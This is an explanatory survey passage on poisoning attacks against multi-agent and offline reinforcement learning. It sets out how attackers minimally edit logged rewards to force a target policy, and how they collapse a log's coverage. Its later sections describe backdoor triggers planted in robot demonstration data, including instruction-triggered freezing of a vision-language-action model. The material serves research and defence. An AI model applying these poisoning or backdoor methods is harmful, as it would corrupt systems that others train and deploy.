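# Online and offline learning in multi-agent systems: which attacks each makes feasible

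## Learning from live feedback and learning from logs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn from rewards how to act in a shared environment. The agents might be cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse or programs bidding in a market. Each agent's actions affect the others' rewards, and the others may be learning at the same time.

In online learning, an agent's current behaviour generates the data it learns from next. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no new interaction during training. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for preferring offline learning, which is that an online algorithm experiments, especially early on, before it has learned much. Experimenting is harmless in a simulator but can do great harm when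 the environment consists of patients, students or customers. Training on logs of a system's normal operation avoids this risk.

The choice also affects security. An attacker can poison either kind of learner by changing what it learns from so that it learns something the attacker wants. But tampering with a stream of rewards as they arrive is very different from tampering with a finished log.

### The Markov game

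The standard model for both settings is the Markov game. At each step, all the agents observe the state of the environment and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action. The joint action determines, usually with some randomness, each agent's reward and the next state. After a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, the episode ends and a new one begins. The model doesn't restrict how the agents' rewards relate to each other, so it covers full cooperation, open conflict and everything in between.

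A game with $m$ agents is a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, H)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$, and $H$ is the horizon. A joint action is $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. When the agents take $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$, and agent $i$'s average reward for that step is $R_{i,h}(s,a)$.

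The number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of the individual action sets, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this the curse of multiagents in *V-Learning*. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state, far more than any log will contain or any live learner will try.

A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that says which action agent $i$ takes in each state, possibly at random. The Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect after a given action in a given state, and in a game that means a given joint action. At the last step it is just the reward. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

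$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,a) = R_{i,h}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')$ is what agent $i$ can expect from state $s'$ onward if everyone follows $\pi$. The recursion matters for poisoning because a false reward at a late step also distorts the Q-values of the earlier steps that lead to it.

With several agents, there is usually no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Game theorists look for an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent randomises independently, and none can gain by changing only its own policy. Outside two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

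In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, and no agent would gain by ignoring the signal and committing to an independent policy. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other arrangements, and learning agents tend to end up somewhere in this larger set. Jin and colleagues show that agents who each run their V-learning algorithm, without a central controller, find a coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes that depends on the size of the largest individual action set, not on the product of all the agents' action set sizes.

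Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker can make its preferred behaviour the only Nash equilibrium and still fail, because the agents may settle on a different coarse correlated equilibrium.

Dominance is the condition that leaves the least room for doubt. A dominant action is best for an agent whatever the others do. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask for it in every state and at every step, with a small margin $\iota > 0$:

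$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}\big(s,(\pi_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big) \ge Q_{i,h}^{\pi}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big) + \iota$$

for every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. If such a policy exists, predicting what the agents will do takes very little theory. One only has to assume that they avoid actions that are worse in every case.

### A two-player example

The game below has two players, one state and one step, and is small enough to check by hand. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

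| | Player 2 chooses action 1 | Player 2 chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses action 1** | 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| **Player 1 chooses action 2** | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 |

Wu and colleagues use the same game with payoffs three times as large. Dividing these payoffs by three puts every reward between 0 and 1, the range that Liu and Lai assume for live learners.

If player 2 chooses action 1, player 1 gets 1 from action 1 and 2/3 from action 2. If player 2 chooses action 2, player 1 gets 1/3 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Action 1 is better by 1/3 in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so action 1 is dominant for both players. Both choosing action 1 is therefore the only equilibrium, even if we allow coarse correlated equilibria, because if a shared signal had player 1 taking action 2 with probability $p$, player 1 could gain $p/3$ by ignoring the signal and always taking action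 1.

Choosing action 1 adds 1/3 to a player's own payoff and 2/3 to the other player's. Each player's payoff therefore depends more on the other player's choice than on their own, which makes it harder to learn from logs.

### The live loop

Online learning runs as a cycle:

1. Each agent observes the state and picks an action with its current policy.
2. The joint action reaches the environment, which produces a reward for each agent and moves to the next state.
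3. The agents carry on until the horizon, then update their policies from what they observed.
4. The next episode starts with the updated policies, which lead to different states and joint actions, and so to different data.

The usual measure of success is regret. After $K$ episodes, agent $i$'s regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned against the policies the others actually played:

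$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K) = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^k} - V_i^{\pi^k} \right].$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode shrinks to zero. In the example game, action 1 is always better by 1/3, so a player who has taken action 2 $n$ times has a regret of $n/3$. The player is therefore a no-regret learner exactly when the share of rounds in which they take action 2 shrinks to zero.

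An online learner has to try things, and many online algorithms do so through optimism. They put a range around the estimated value of each action and favour the action whose range has the highest upper end. An action with few trials has a wide range, so the learner tries it, and the range narrows. If the rewards are genuine, trying an overrated action soon corrects its estimate.

### The logged loop

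In offline learning, all interaction ends before learning begins. The dataset contains the states, joint actions and rewards recorded while earlier agents followed a behaviour policy. The learners compute policies from this dataset and deploy them. If the data leave them uncertain about an action, they cannot test it.

An agent's conclusions also depend on how much of each record it sees. Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an agent may see only its own actions and rewards, the joint actions with its own rewards, or everything. The first level can badly mislead an agent even when nobody has tampered with the log. In an invented log of 100 rounds of the example game, player 1 plays action 1 and player 2 plays action 2 in 45 rounds, they do the reverse in another 45, and each matching pair occurs in 5. If player 1 sees only its own actions and rewards, it finds that action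 1 averages 0.4 and action 2 averages 0.6, so action 1 looks worse even though it is dominant. Sorting the records by player 2's action would correct the error, as would a few live rounds in which player 1 switched actions while player 2's play stayed the same.

Coverage is how much of the space of states and joint actions a dataset contains. For a single agent, theorists measure it with the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$, which is the largest value of $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$. Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ would visit state $s$ and take action $a$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. The error in estimating the policy's value grows with the square root of the coefficient, which is infinite if $\pi$ would visit any pair that never occurs in the data.

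A learner that picks whatever looks best in the log needs good coverage of every policy it might consider, because a policy with few records can look best by chance. A pessimistic learner avoids most of this requirement by judging each option by the low end of the plausible range for its mean reward. Suppose one action has 1,000 records with an average reward of 0.7, so that its true mean plausibly lies between 0.66 and 0.74. Another has three records averaging 0.9, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 1. The pessimistic learner takes the first action. An optimistic learner compares the high ends and takes the second, which is sensible online because it immediately gets another record to test its estimate. Offline, it can't collect that record.

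Jiang and Xie show what this buys. Write $R(a)$ for the true mean reward of an action, $R^-(a)$ for the lower end of its range, $a^*$ for the best action and $\hat a$ for the pessimist's pick. As long as the ranges contain the true means,

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*),$$

because $R(\hat a)$ is at least $R^-(\hat a)$, which is at least $R^-(a^*)$. The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action, however poor they are about the rest.

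Games require more than this. Even with two players in direct conflict, a log of only equilibrium play is not enough to learn the equilibrium, because whether play is an equilibrium depends on what would happen if a player deviated. Jiang and Xie report that unilateral coverage is sufficient, meaning that the data contain the equilibrium and every case in which one agent departs from it while the others keep to it. In the example game, these are three of the four cells. The fourth, where both players choose action 2, is needed only to establish that action 1 is dominant. With ten agents, ten actions each, and an equilibrium without randomness, unilateral coverage requires 91 joint actions per state rather than all ten billion.

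That is a large reduction, but the condition refers to an equilibrium that the learner has not yet found. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this a circularity problem and notes that it makes the condition hard to verify in practice. The paper avoids explicit pessimism by penalizing the learner for straying from a reference policy. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the analysis to zero-sum games in which the players hold different information, and finds that the information structure changes the coverage requirement by changing the equilibrium.

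A log of a large game cannot provide even unilateral coverage. Nguyen and Wellman (2026) observe in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner generally cannot confirm that a proposed solution is an equilibrium, so they choose among candidates instead. Their method trains several models of the game on the same log, treats disagreement between the models as a sign of missing data, and favours strategies for which the log covers both the play itself and the possible deviations well. On a two-player bargaining game with logs of 500 to 2,000 rounds, players tended to have less to gain by deviating from its solutions than from those of the comparison methods. The method is a sensible way to handle gaps in honest data, but if someone altered a well-recorded part of the log, the models would not disagree there and the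 method would not avoid that part.

### Where an attacker can enter

When agents learn from live feedback, the most exposed point is the channel between them and the environment. Liu and Lai place their attacker there. It observes the states, actions and rewards, and can replace an agent's action before the environment receives it or a reward before the agent does. The agent notices neither change and attributes the reward it receives to the action it meant to take. An attacker can also take part in the game. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker that influences the victim through a peer's behaviour, without tampering with the victim's rewards or observations.

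When agents learn from logs, an attacker can reach them through the data supply. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setting where anyone can share experience data and developers train on what they find. The attacker is a malicious provider or processor who alters part of the dataset, keeping the changes few and small to escape detection. A participant in the original play could also have shaped the log by acting oddly at the time. Changes to the source data have no effect once the learner has its copy.

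An attacker with the whole log can read all of it before changing anything, and can compute in advance the smallest set of changes that achieves its goal. A live attacker can't see all the data first, but it can see how the learner responds and adjust. An attack is called adaptive if its next manipulation depends on what the learner has learned so far, and such attacks aren't possible on a finished dataset.

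Attackers' goals vary less between the loops. Many attackers want the agents to learn a particular target policy. Others want to maximise a reward function of their own, or just make the victim do badly. Attack cost is the total amount of manipulation. Wu and colleagues sum the absolute changes to the rewards in the log. Liu and Lai sum the absolute changes to live rewards and add one for each action replaced. They call an attack successful if the number of times the agents depart from the target policy grows more slowly than the total number of steps, and also efficient if the attack cost grows more slowly than the number of steps.

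A no-regret learner makes that second condition easier for the attacker to meet. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism for a single agent. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner strays from the target. If the altered rewards make the target look strictly best, the share of episodes in which a no-regret learner strays shrinks toward zero, and so does the share in which the attacker has to intervene. Some environments resist this attack. The paper gives a test that identifies them within a class where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. In the resistant environments, the total alteration needed to force the target grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no defences.

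How much the attacker knows also matters. In Liu and Lai's scheme, a white-box attacker has full information about the game. A gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' algorithm, but has a target policy. A black-box attacker lacks even the target policy and has only a reward function it wants maximised. Other papers use these labels differently. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and has the trained policy's weights and architecture, which is knowledge of the victim rather than the game. A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting therefore means little unless it specifies what is hidden from the attacker.

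The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they occur, mainly separating training from use. Poisoning happens during training and changes what the agent learns. A test-time attack feeds misleading observations to the finished policy or interferes with its actions, but doesn't change the policy itself, which behaves as before once the interference stops. A backdoor involves both stages, because the attacker plants it during training and it stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in use. The division is clear for an offline learner, whose training ends, but if an agent keeps learning in deployment, a misleading observation can also become training data.

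Suppose an attacker wants both players of the example game to settle on action 2. If the players learn offline, the attacker has to reach the log before training and rewrite enough of it in one go. Attacking online learners instead requires access to the feedback channel and responding as the players explore. The questions to settle are how the two attacks compare in access, timing and effort, and how long the damage lasts after the attacker has gone, first for small games like this one and then for far larger systems.

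## Poisoning a logged dataset that several agents learn from

An attacker with access to a log before training can edit it once, so it wants the smallest edit that works. Wu and colleagues find that edit for an attacker who changes only the rewards, not the recorded states or joint actions. The attacker has the whole log and a target policy, which need not be an equilibrium of the real game, and is not one of the agents. After the edit, each agent sees all the joint actions but only its own rewards, and computes its policy separately.

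The attacker doesn't know the agents' algorithm or how they would choose between several equilibria. It assumes only that each agent avoids an action if another is better whatever the other agents do, so it tries to make the target policy dominant in the poisoned data.

### Editing a one-step game

The simplest case has one state, one step and agents who take the average recorded reward for each joint action at face value. Write $r_i^{0,(k)}$ for agent $i$'s true reward in record $k$, $r_i^{\dagger,(k)}$ for the edited one, and $R_i^\dagger(a)$ for the average of the edited rewards over all records of joint action $a$. The attacker solves

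$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{k,i} \left| r_i^{\dagger,(k)} - r_i^{0,(k)} \right|$$

$$\text{subject to } R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^\dagger(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota \quad \text{and} \quad -b \le r_i^{\dagger,(k)} \le b .$$

The first constraint is the dominance condition with margin $\iota$, applied to the poisoned averages. It must hold for every agent, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. The second constraint keeps each reward inside the range that the agents know to be possible. Only the width of that range, $2b$, matters here, and it is 1 in the example game.

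Suppose the log of the example game has 10,000 records, 2,500 for each joint action, and the margin is 0.1. The attacker wants player 1 to play action 1 and player 2 to play action 2. It can leave player 1's rewards alone, because action 1 is already better for player 1 by 1/3 in both cases. Player 2, however, loses 1/3 by playing action 2, whatever player 1 does. The attacker has to reverse that difference twice, once for each action of player 1, and moving one average costs 2,500 times the distance moved. The total is

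$$2 \times 2{,}500 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1\right) \approx 2{,}167 .$$

This figure, like the later ones for the example game, is an illustration based on published constraints and does not appear in any of the papers. It is an average change of about 0.11 to each of the 20,000 recorded rewards. To get both players to choose action 2, which gives each of them nothing, the attacker would have to mislead player 1 in the same way, and the total change to the rewards would double to about 4,333.

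When both actions have the same number of records, lowering the rewards for action 1 takes the same total change as raising those for action 2. In an uneven log, the attacker edits the rewards for whichever action has fewer records, because this takes less total change. Suppose that in the 5,000 rounds where player 1 chose action 2, player 2 chose action 1 in 4,900 and action 2 in 100. Raising those 100 rewards by 0.43 each is a total change of about 43, compared with 1,083 when the rounds are evenly split.

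Attacking each agent separately wastes effort. A single-agent attack considers only one agent's logged actions and rewards, ignoring what the others did. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the same game when the target is for both players to choose action 1. Action 1 is already dominant, so a joint attacker changes nothing. A single-agent attacker sees only that each action's reward varies, and may have to alter rewards to put action 1 ahead. In the invented 100-round log, where action 2 looked better by 0.2, putting action 1 ahead by 0.1 would require changing each player's rewards by a total of 15.

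The joint attacker can make fewer changes to the data only if each agent groups its records by the other agents' actions. If the agents saw only their own actions, the joint attacker's plan to leave the data unchanged would fail.

### Agents who allow for sampling error

Careful offline learners allow for error in the recorded averages. Wu and colleagues model this with a set of plausible games. A game is plausible if each of its mean rewards is within $\rho^R$ of the recorded average and its transition probabilities are within a distance $\rho^P$ of the recorded frequencies. Both distances shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The attacker assumes that the agents will learn a solution to some game in this set but doesn't know which game, so it makes the target dominant in all of them.

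With the right distances, the set includes the games that optimistic and pessimistic learners construct. Pessimism therefore doesn't protect learners from this attack, because the attacker has falsified averages that are computed from many records.

The attacker has to change the rewards more when the learners use confidence ranges. In a one-step game, the low end of the target action's range must exceed the high end of every alternative's range by $\iota$, so the attacker has to cover two half-widths as well as the margin. In the example game, a standard 95% confidence range has a half-width of $\rho^R \approx 0.042$ for 2,500 records, which raises the total change in rewards from 2,167 to about 2,585.

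### Working backwards through longer games

When a game has several steps, errors in later estimates carry over into earlier ones. The attacker allows for this by working backwards from the last step. It keeps a low estimate $\underline{Q}$ and a high estimate $\overline{Q}$ of each Q-value that any plausible game could produce:

$$\underline{Q}_{i,h}(s,a) = \min_{R} R + \min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \underline{Q}_{i,h+1}\big(s', \pi^\dagger_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

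where $R$ and $P$ range over the plausible rewards and transition probabilities for that state, step and joint action. The high estimate has maxima in place of the minima. At the last step only the reward term remains. Later steps enter at the value of the target policy, since the attack makes that policy dominant there too. The dominance constraint becomes

$$\underline{Q}_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big) \ge \overline{Q}_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big) + \iota$$

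in every state and at every step. The agents need not compute Q-values themselves. The attacker uses them because they define dominance.

This problem reduces to a linear program, despite having minimisations nested inside a minimisation, and standard software solves linear programs efficiently even when they are large. The attacker changes no actions, so the record counts are constants and each average is a linear function of the edited rewards. A helper variable for each reward turns the absolute values in the cost into linear terms. The minimum over transition probabilities is harder to make linear, because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown future values. For any fixed future values, however, that minimum is a small linear program. Its dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, has constraints that are linear in the future values, so the attacker can put them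 directly into the main program.

### What the log must contain

A guaranteed attack needs full coverage, which means at least one record of every joint action in every state at every step. Wu and colleagues give an example with two players and two actions each, in which the log contains 4, 10 and 2 records of three joint actions and none of the fourth, which is the attacker's target. The attacker can't edit records that don't exist, and a cautious learner may assume that the missing joint action has the minimum reward, $-b$. The target could then be dominant only if an alternative had a reward below that minimum.

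A gap elsewhere in the table causes the opposite problem, because a learner may assume that a missing alternative gives the maximum reward. The attack might still work on other learners, but the attacker can no longer be sure that it will succeed.

One record per joint action isn't enough for learners who allow for error. With a standard choice of range, an attack exists whenever every count satisfies

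$$N_h(s,a) \ge \frac{4b^2 (H+1)^2 \log\left(H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta\right)}{(2b-\iota)^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of joint actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the ranges miss the truth. For the example game with $\delta = 0.05$, that is 22 records of each joint action. Stretching the game to 20 steps raises it to about 4,000 records of each joint action at every step, because the ranges accumulate as the calculation runs backwards. The condition is sufficient, so an attack may also succeed with less.

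In a small, well-explored game, a good log therefore helps the attacker as well as the learner. In a large game, no log will contain every joint action, so the guarantee does not apply. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an adversary who corrupts data collection, and can add, delete or alter whole trajectories, from one who modifies individual transitions afterwards. The first kind of adversary could add some of the missing joint actions, with rewards chosen to suit the attack.

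### How the cost grows

The cost depends on how far each agent is from preferring the target already. Wu and colleagues call this distance the dominance gap. For agent $i$ in a one-step game, when the others play $a_{-i}$, it is

$$d_i(a_{-i}) = \Big[ \max_{a_i \ne \pi_i^\dagger} \big(\hat R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) + \rho^R\big) - \big(\hat R_i(\pi_i^\dagger,a_{-i}) - \rho^R\big) + \iota \Big]_+ ,$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the average reward before the attack, $\rho^R$ is the half-range for the joint action in question, and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of these gaps, plus a small correction. The cheapest attack costs at least $\Delta$ times the smallest record count and at most $\Delta$ times the largest. In the evenly spread example log the two counts are equal, so the bounds meet at 2,167.

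Each agent has a separate gap for every combination of the others' actions. With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, that makes $nA^{n-1}$ gaps in every state at every step, and some games require the attacker to close all of them. In the worst case that Wu and colleagues construct, each agent receives the lowest possible reward for its target action and the highest for anything else. If $\underline{N}$ is the smallest record count, the attack on that game costs at least

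$$\underline{N}\, H\, |\mathcal{S}|\, n A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho^R + \iota).$$

With ten actions per agent, the factor $nA^{n-1}$ is 20 for two agents and ten billion for ten.

The bound grows quickly, but a log with full coverage grows even faster. In this worst case, where every joint action is recorded equally often, the log contains $\underline{N} H |\mathcal{S}| n A^n$ rewards. The bound is therefore $(2b + 2\rho^R + \iota)/A$ per reward, which does not depend directly on the number of agents. With ten actions, this is a little over a tenth of the full reward range. An attacker who can rewrite the file with a script may not care about the total. In large games, the need for coverage is a more serious obstacle.

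In a game with several steps, the total change an attacker must make to the data isn't simply the sum of the changes needed to attack each step separately. Raising a late reward that the target policy leads to can also make the target's earlier actions look better, so one edit can help at several steps. This saving disappears if the data leave the transitions so uncertain that every next state could be equally likely. No action can then be relied on to lead to a particular state, and the attacker must change the data by at least the sum of the separate amounts. When the averages are precise, however, the whole attack requires only slightly more change than that sum.

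### Settling for a Nash equilibrium

The attacker can often get the same behaviour with smaller changes to the data than dominance requires. In the example game, player 1 has a dominant action, action 1, from the start. If player 2 works this out, it only needs to compare its own actions for the case where player 1 chooses action 1. The attacker can therefore alter only that comparison, which makes the target the only equilibrium with a total change of about 1,083 instead of 2,167. The attacker has to assume, however, that player 2 reasons about player 1.

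Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, develop this weaker goal for two-player zero-sum games. Each record now contains one number, which player 1 gains and player 2 loses. The paper defines the unique Nash set of a target as all the games in which the target is the only Nash equilibrium. If the target involves no randomness, a one-step game belongs to the set exactly when each player would strictly lose by deviating alone. With a margin, that is

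$$R(a_1, \pi_2^\dagger) + \iota \le R(\pi_1^\dagger, \pi_2^\dagger) \le R(\pi_1^\dagger, a_2) - \iota$$

for every alternative $a_1$ and $a_2$. For longer games the same condition applies to the Q-values in each state at each step.

Strictness guarantees uniqueness because equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. If there were a second equilibrium in which player 1 used a different strategy, player 1 could use that strategy against the opponent's target strategy without losing anything, which the strict inequality forbids. The argument fails outside zero-sum games. For example, when two drivers choose a side of the road, both keeping left and both keeping right are strict equilibria.

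The attacker also needs a model of what the agents will infer from the poisoned data, which the paper calls the attacker's theory of mind of the victims. This model is again a set of plausible games, and the attack succeeds if the edits move the whole set inside the unique Nash set. Approximating the set of plausible games with a box around a central estimate makes the attacker's problem a linear program.

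The attack needs records only of joint actions in which at least one player follows the target. With two players and ten actions each, that is 19 of the 100 joint actions, and the attack must satisfy 18 inequalities instead of the 180 needed for dominance. Unilateral coverage requires these same joint actions, so a log good enough for learners to find a real equilibrium contains roughly the records an attacker needs to fake one.

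Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on rock-paper-scissors with a log of five records, one for each joint action in which at least one player chose rock. Making "both play rock" the only equilibrium requires changing the data by 2.02, compared with 4 for their cruder, hand-built attack. The dominance attack is impossible because the log lacks the other four joint actions.

A second test uses matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. With 100 randomly generated rewards for each joint action, faking an equilibrium requires a total reward change of 99.47 on average, compared with 198.38 for the dominance attack.

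Much of that second reduction seems to come from how the edits are counted. The dominance attack edits the two players' rewards separately and counts both edits, whereas a single edit to a zero-sum log changes both players' rewards. If we look only at the average rewards in this game, raising one cell just enough to create the equilibrium also makes the target dominant. The rock-paper-scissors result is the better evidence, since there the weaker goal makes an otherwise impossible attack possible.

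An attacker generally can't fake a unique equilibrium in which players randomise, because tiny changes in the estimated rewards shift the exact probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, though, a policy that is the only Nash equilibrium in every state and at every step is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so an attacker who makes its target the unique Nash equilibrium need not worry that the agents will settle on some other coarse correlated equilibrium.

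Reward poisoning assumes that victims learn their own preferences from data. If they already know what they want, an attacker who is one of the players can lie about its own preferences instead. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study such misinformation attacks. In their example, the victim chooses a row and the attacker a column, with the victim's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
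|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker actually prefers left. A victim who knows this plays down, and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim plays up, and the attacker then plays left and gets 5. If a shared log contains everyone's rewards, the attacker could create this false belief by changing only its own rewards in the log.

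McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker can compute such lies efficiently if it limits itself to fake preferences that give it an apparently dominant strategy. It can't induce arbitrary behaviour this way, because the victim still responds sensibly to its own true rewards. A victim that ignores the claim altogether and prepares for the worst also loses out. In this game it plays up and down with equal probability and secures only 0.5, half of what it would get against an honest opponent.

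### Attacks on larger learners

The results so far concern games small enough to write out as tables. Attacks on neural networks trained from logs lack the guarantee and are evaluated by experiment. The ones described next all have a single learner, and they show which parts of the theory carry over to neural networks.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who has the full dataset but knows nothing about the learning algorithm and can't watch the training. It wants the learner to perform badly and has no particular target policy. Their policy contrast attack starts from the observation that a good offline learner will choose nearly the best-looking policy among those that the log supports. The attacker therefore tries to reverse the ranking of the supported policies:

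1. It flips the sign of every reward in a private copy of the log and trains on the result, which yields one of the worst policies that the data support.
2. It trains a set of good policies, five in the experiments.
3. It raises the reward of each recorded action close to what the bad policy would do, with the largest increase for the closest match.
4. It sets the reward to a low value wherever the recorded action is close to what a good policy would do. If an action is close to both, the increase takes precedence.

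The experiments use simulated walking and running robots. The attacker always trains with a different algorithm from the victim's, and it can change the rewards only as much as flipping the sign of 30% of them at random would. The paper compares its attack with this random flipping and with two attacks adapted from online learning, which promote or penalise the behaviour of a randomly chosen policy. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

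| Log and learning algorithm | No attack | Policy contrast | Random flipping | Better of the two adapted attacks | All rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert play, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert play, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replayed training data, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
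| Walker2D, medium play, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replayed training data, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replayed training data, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

Policy contrast does the most damage in four of the six cases, and it reduces the total score by 32%, compared with 15% for random flipping. However, the results only partly support calling the attack "universal". In one case, an adapted attack almost completely ruins the learner's performance while policy contrast reduces it by 15%, and in another, even random flipping does more damage than policy contrast. When Xu and colleagues trained four algorithms on the same poisoned log, one of them, AWAC, was much more robust than the rest. The budget is also large for an attack that is supposed to stay hidden.

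The most informative row is the Walker2D log of medium play, where the learner keeps 67.7 of its 81.8 points even with every reward flipped. A pessimistic learner stays close to recorded behaviour, and this whole log came from a single, moderately good policy, so false rewards can steer the learner only towards behaviour already in the data. A live attacker does not have this limit, because it can lead the learner away from good behaviour so that the learner never records any.

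Attackers who can alter states and actions as well as rewards can do more damage while changing less of the log. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that reduces the log's coverage. The attack groups similar moments into a few types, finds the rarest sequences of types, and alters those records slightly until they resemble common ones. The learner already has few examples of these sequences, such as turns in a driving log that is mostly straight road. Changing 1% of the data, with each change limited to about 5% of the original magnitude, cut average returns by 83%. The attack also worked on learners that only imitate recorded actions, without using the rewards.

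Attacks did more damage when the attacker could read the whole log. For one algorithm on Walker2D, returns fell from 3,132 to 438 with full access and to 952 when the attacker could read only 1% of the log. Even with 1% access, the attack left the victim with less than a third of its normal return, so someone who contributes a small part of a shared dataset can be dangerous.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) shows another use of full access. The attacker computes each record's temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the value a model predicts and the value implied by the recorded reward and next state. Records with large errors influence training most. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record $i$, the attacker maximises $\sum_i |\delta_i|\,\varepsilon_i$ while keeping $\sum_i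 \varepsilon_i^2$ within a fixed budget. The solution makes each change proportional to $|\delta_i|$.

This allocation cut the return of one algorithm on Walker2D from 3,718 to 681. Changing each of the high-error records by the same amount cut it to 929, and random noise cut it to 3,152. The proportional rule did better than equal changes in all but one of 28 settings. It requires the attacker to know every record's error before changing any of them, which is only possible when the data are already complete. The damage also varied by algorithm, and IQL, another offline algorithm, never lost more than a third of its return.

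### Poisoned demonstrations

Many robots learn by behavioural cloning, copying the actions in recorded demonstrations without using rewards. Poisoning a small amount of this data can plant a backdoor.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested this in a simulated racing game. They chose one action and added a small visual mark to some of the images in which the demonstrator took it. Every recorded action stayed correct, so a reviewer checking whether the demonstrations showed good driving would find nothing wrong. With marks on 2.31% of the dataset, the trained policy took the chosen action in 96% of images with the mark, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the mark, the poisoned policy scored 839 and the clean policy scored 841.

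Once the policy was in use, the damage depended heavily on when the attacker showed the mark. Showing it at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. The score fell to about −4,700 when the attacker chose moments at which the policy was nearly certain of some other action, such as a sharp turn. A backdoor therefore lets an offline attacker regain some ability to adapt, provided that the attacker can still alter the agent's observations after deployment.

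The same weakness appears in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained one on 320 clean recordings of a real pick-and-place task and three poisoned ones. Its success rate was about 50% on normal instructions and zero on instructions containing the trigger, which made the robot freeze in one position. With only one poisoned recording, the success rate on instructions containing the trigger was 6.7%. They chose this setup because open-source robotics projects accept recordings from the community largely on trust. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisons a similar share of the data in simulation, replacing five of 500 demonstrations with complete, successful recordings of the attacker's task.

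Backdoors also work on offline learners that use rewards. *CS-GBA* (2026) selects critical records, adds a trigger to the observed state, changes the action and attaches a high reward. The learner then learns to assign a high value to that action whenever the trigger appears. The attack can poison up to 5% of the data.

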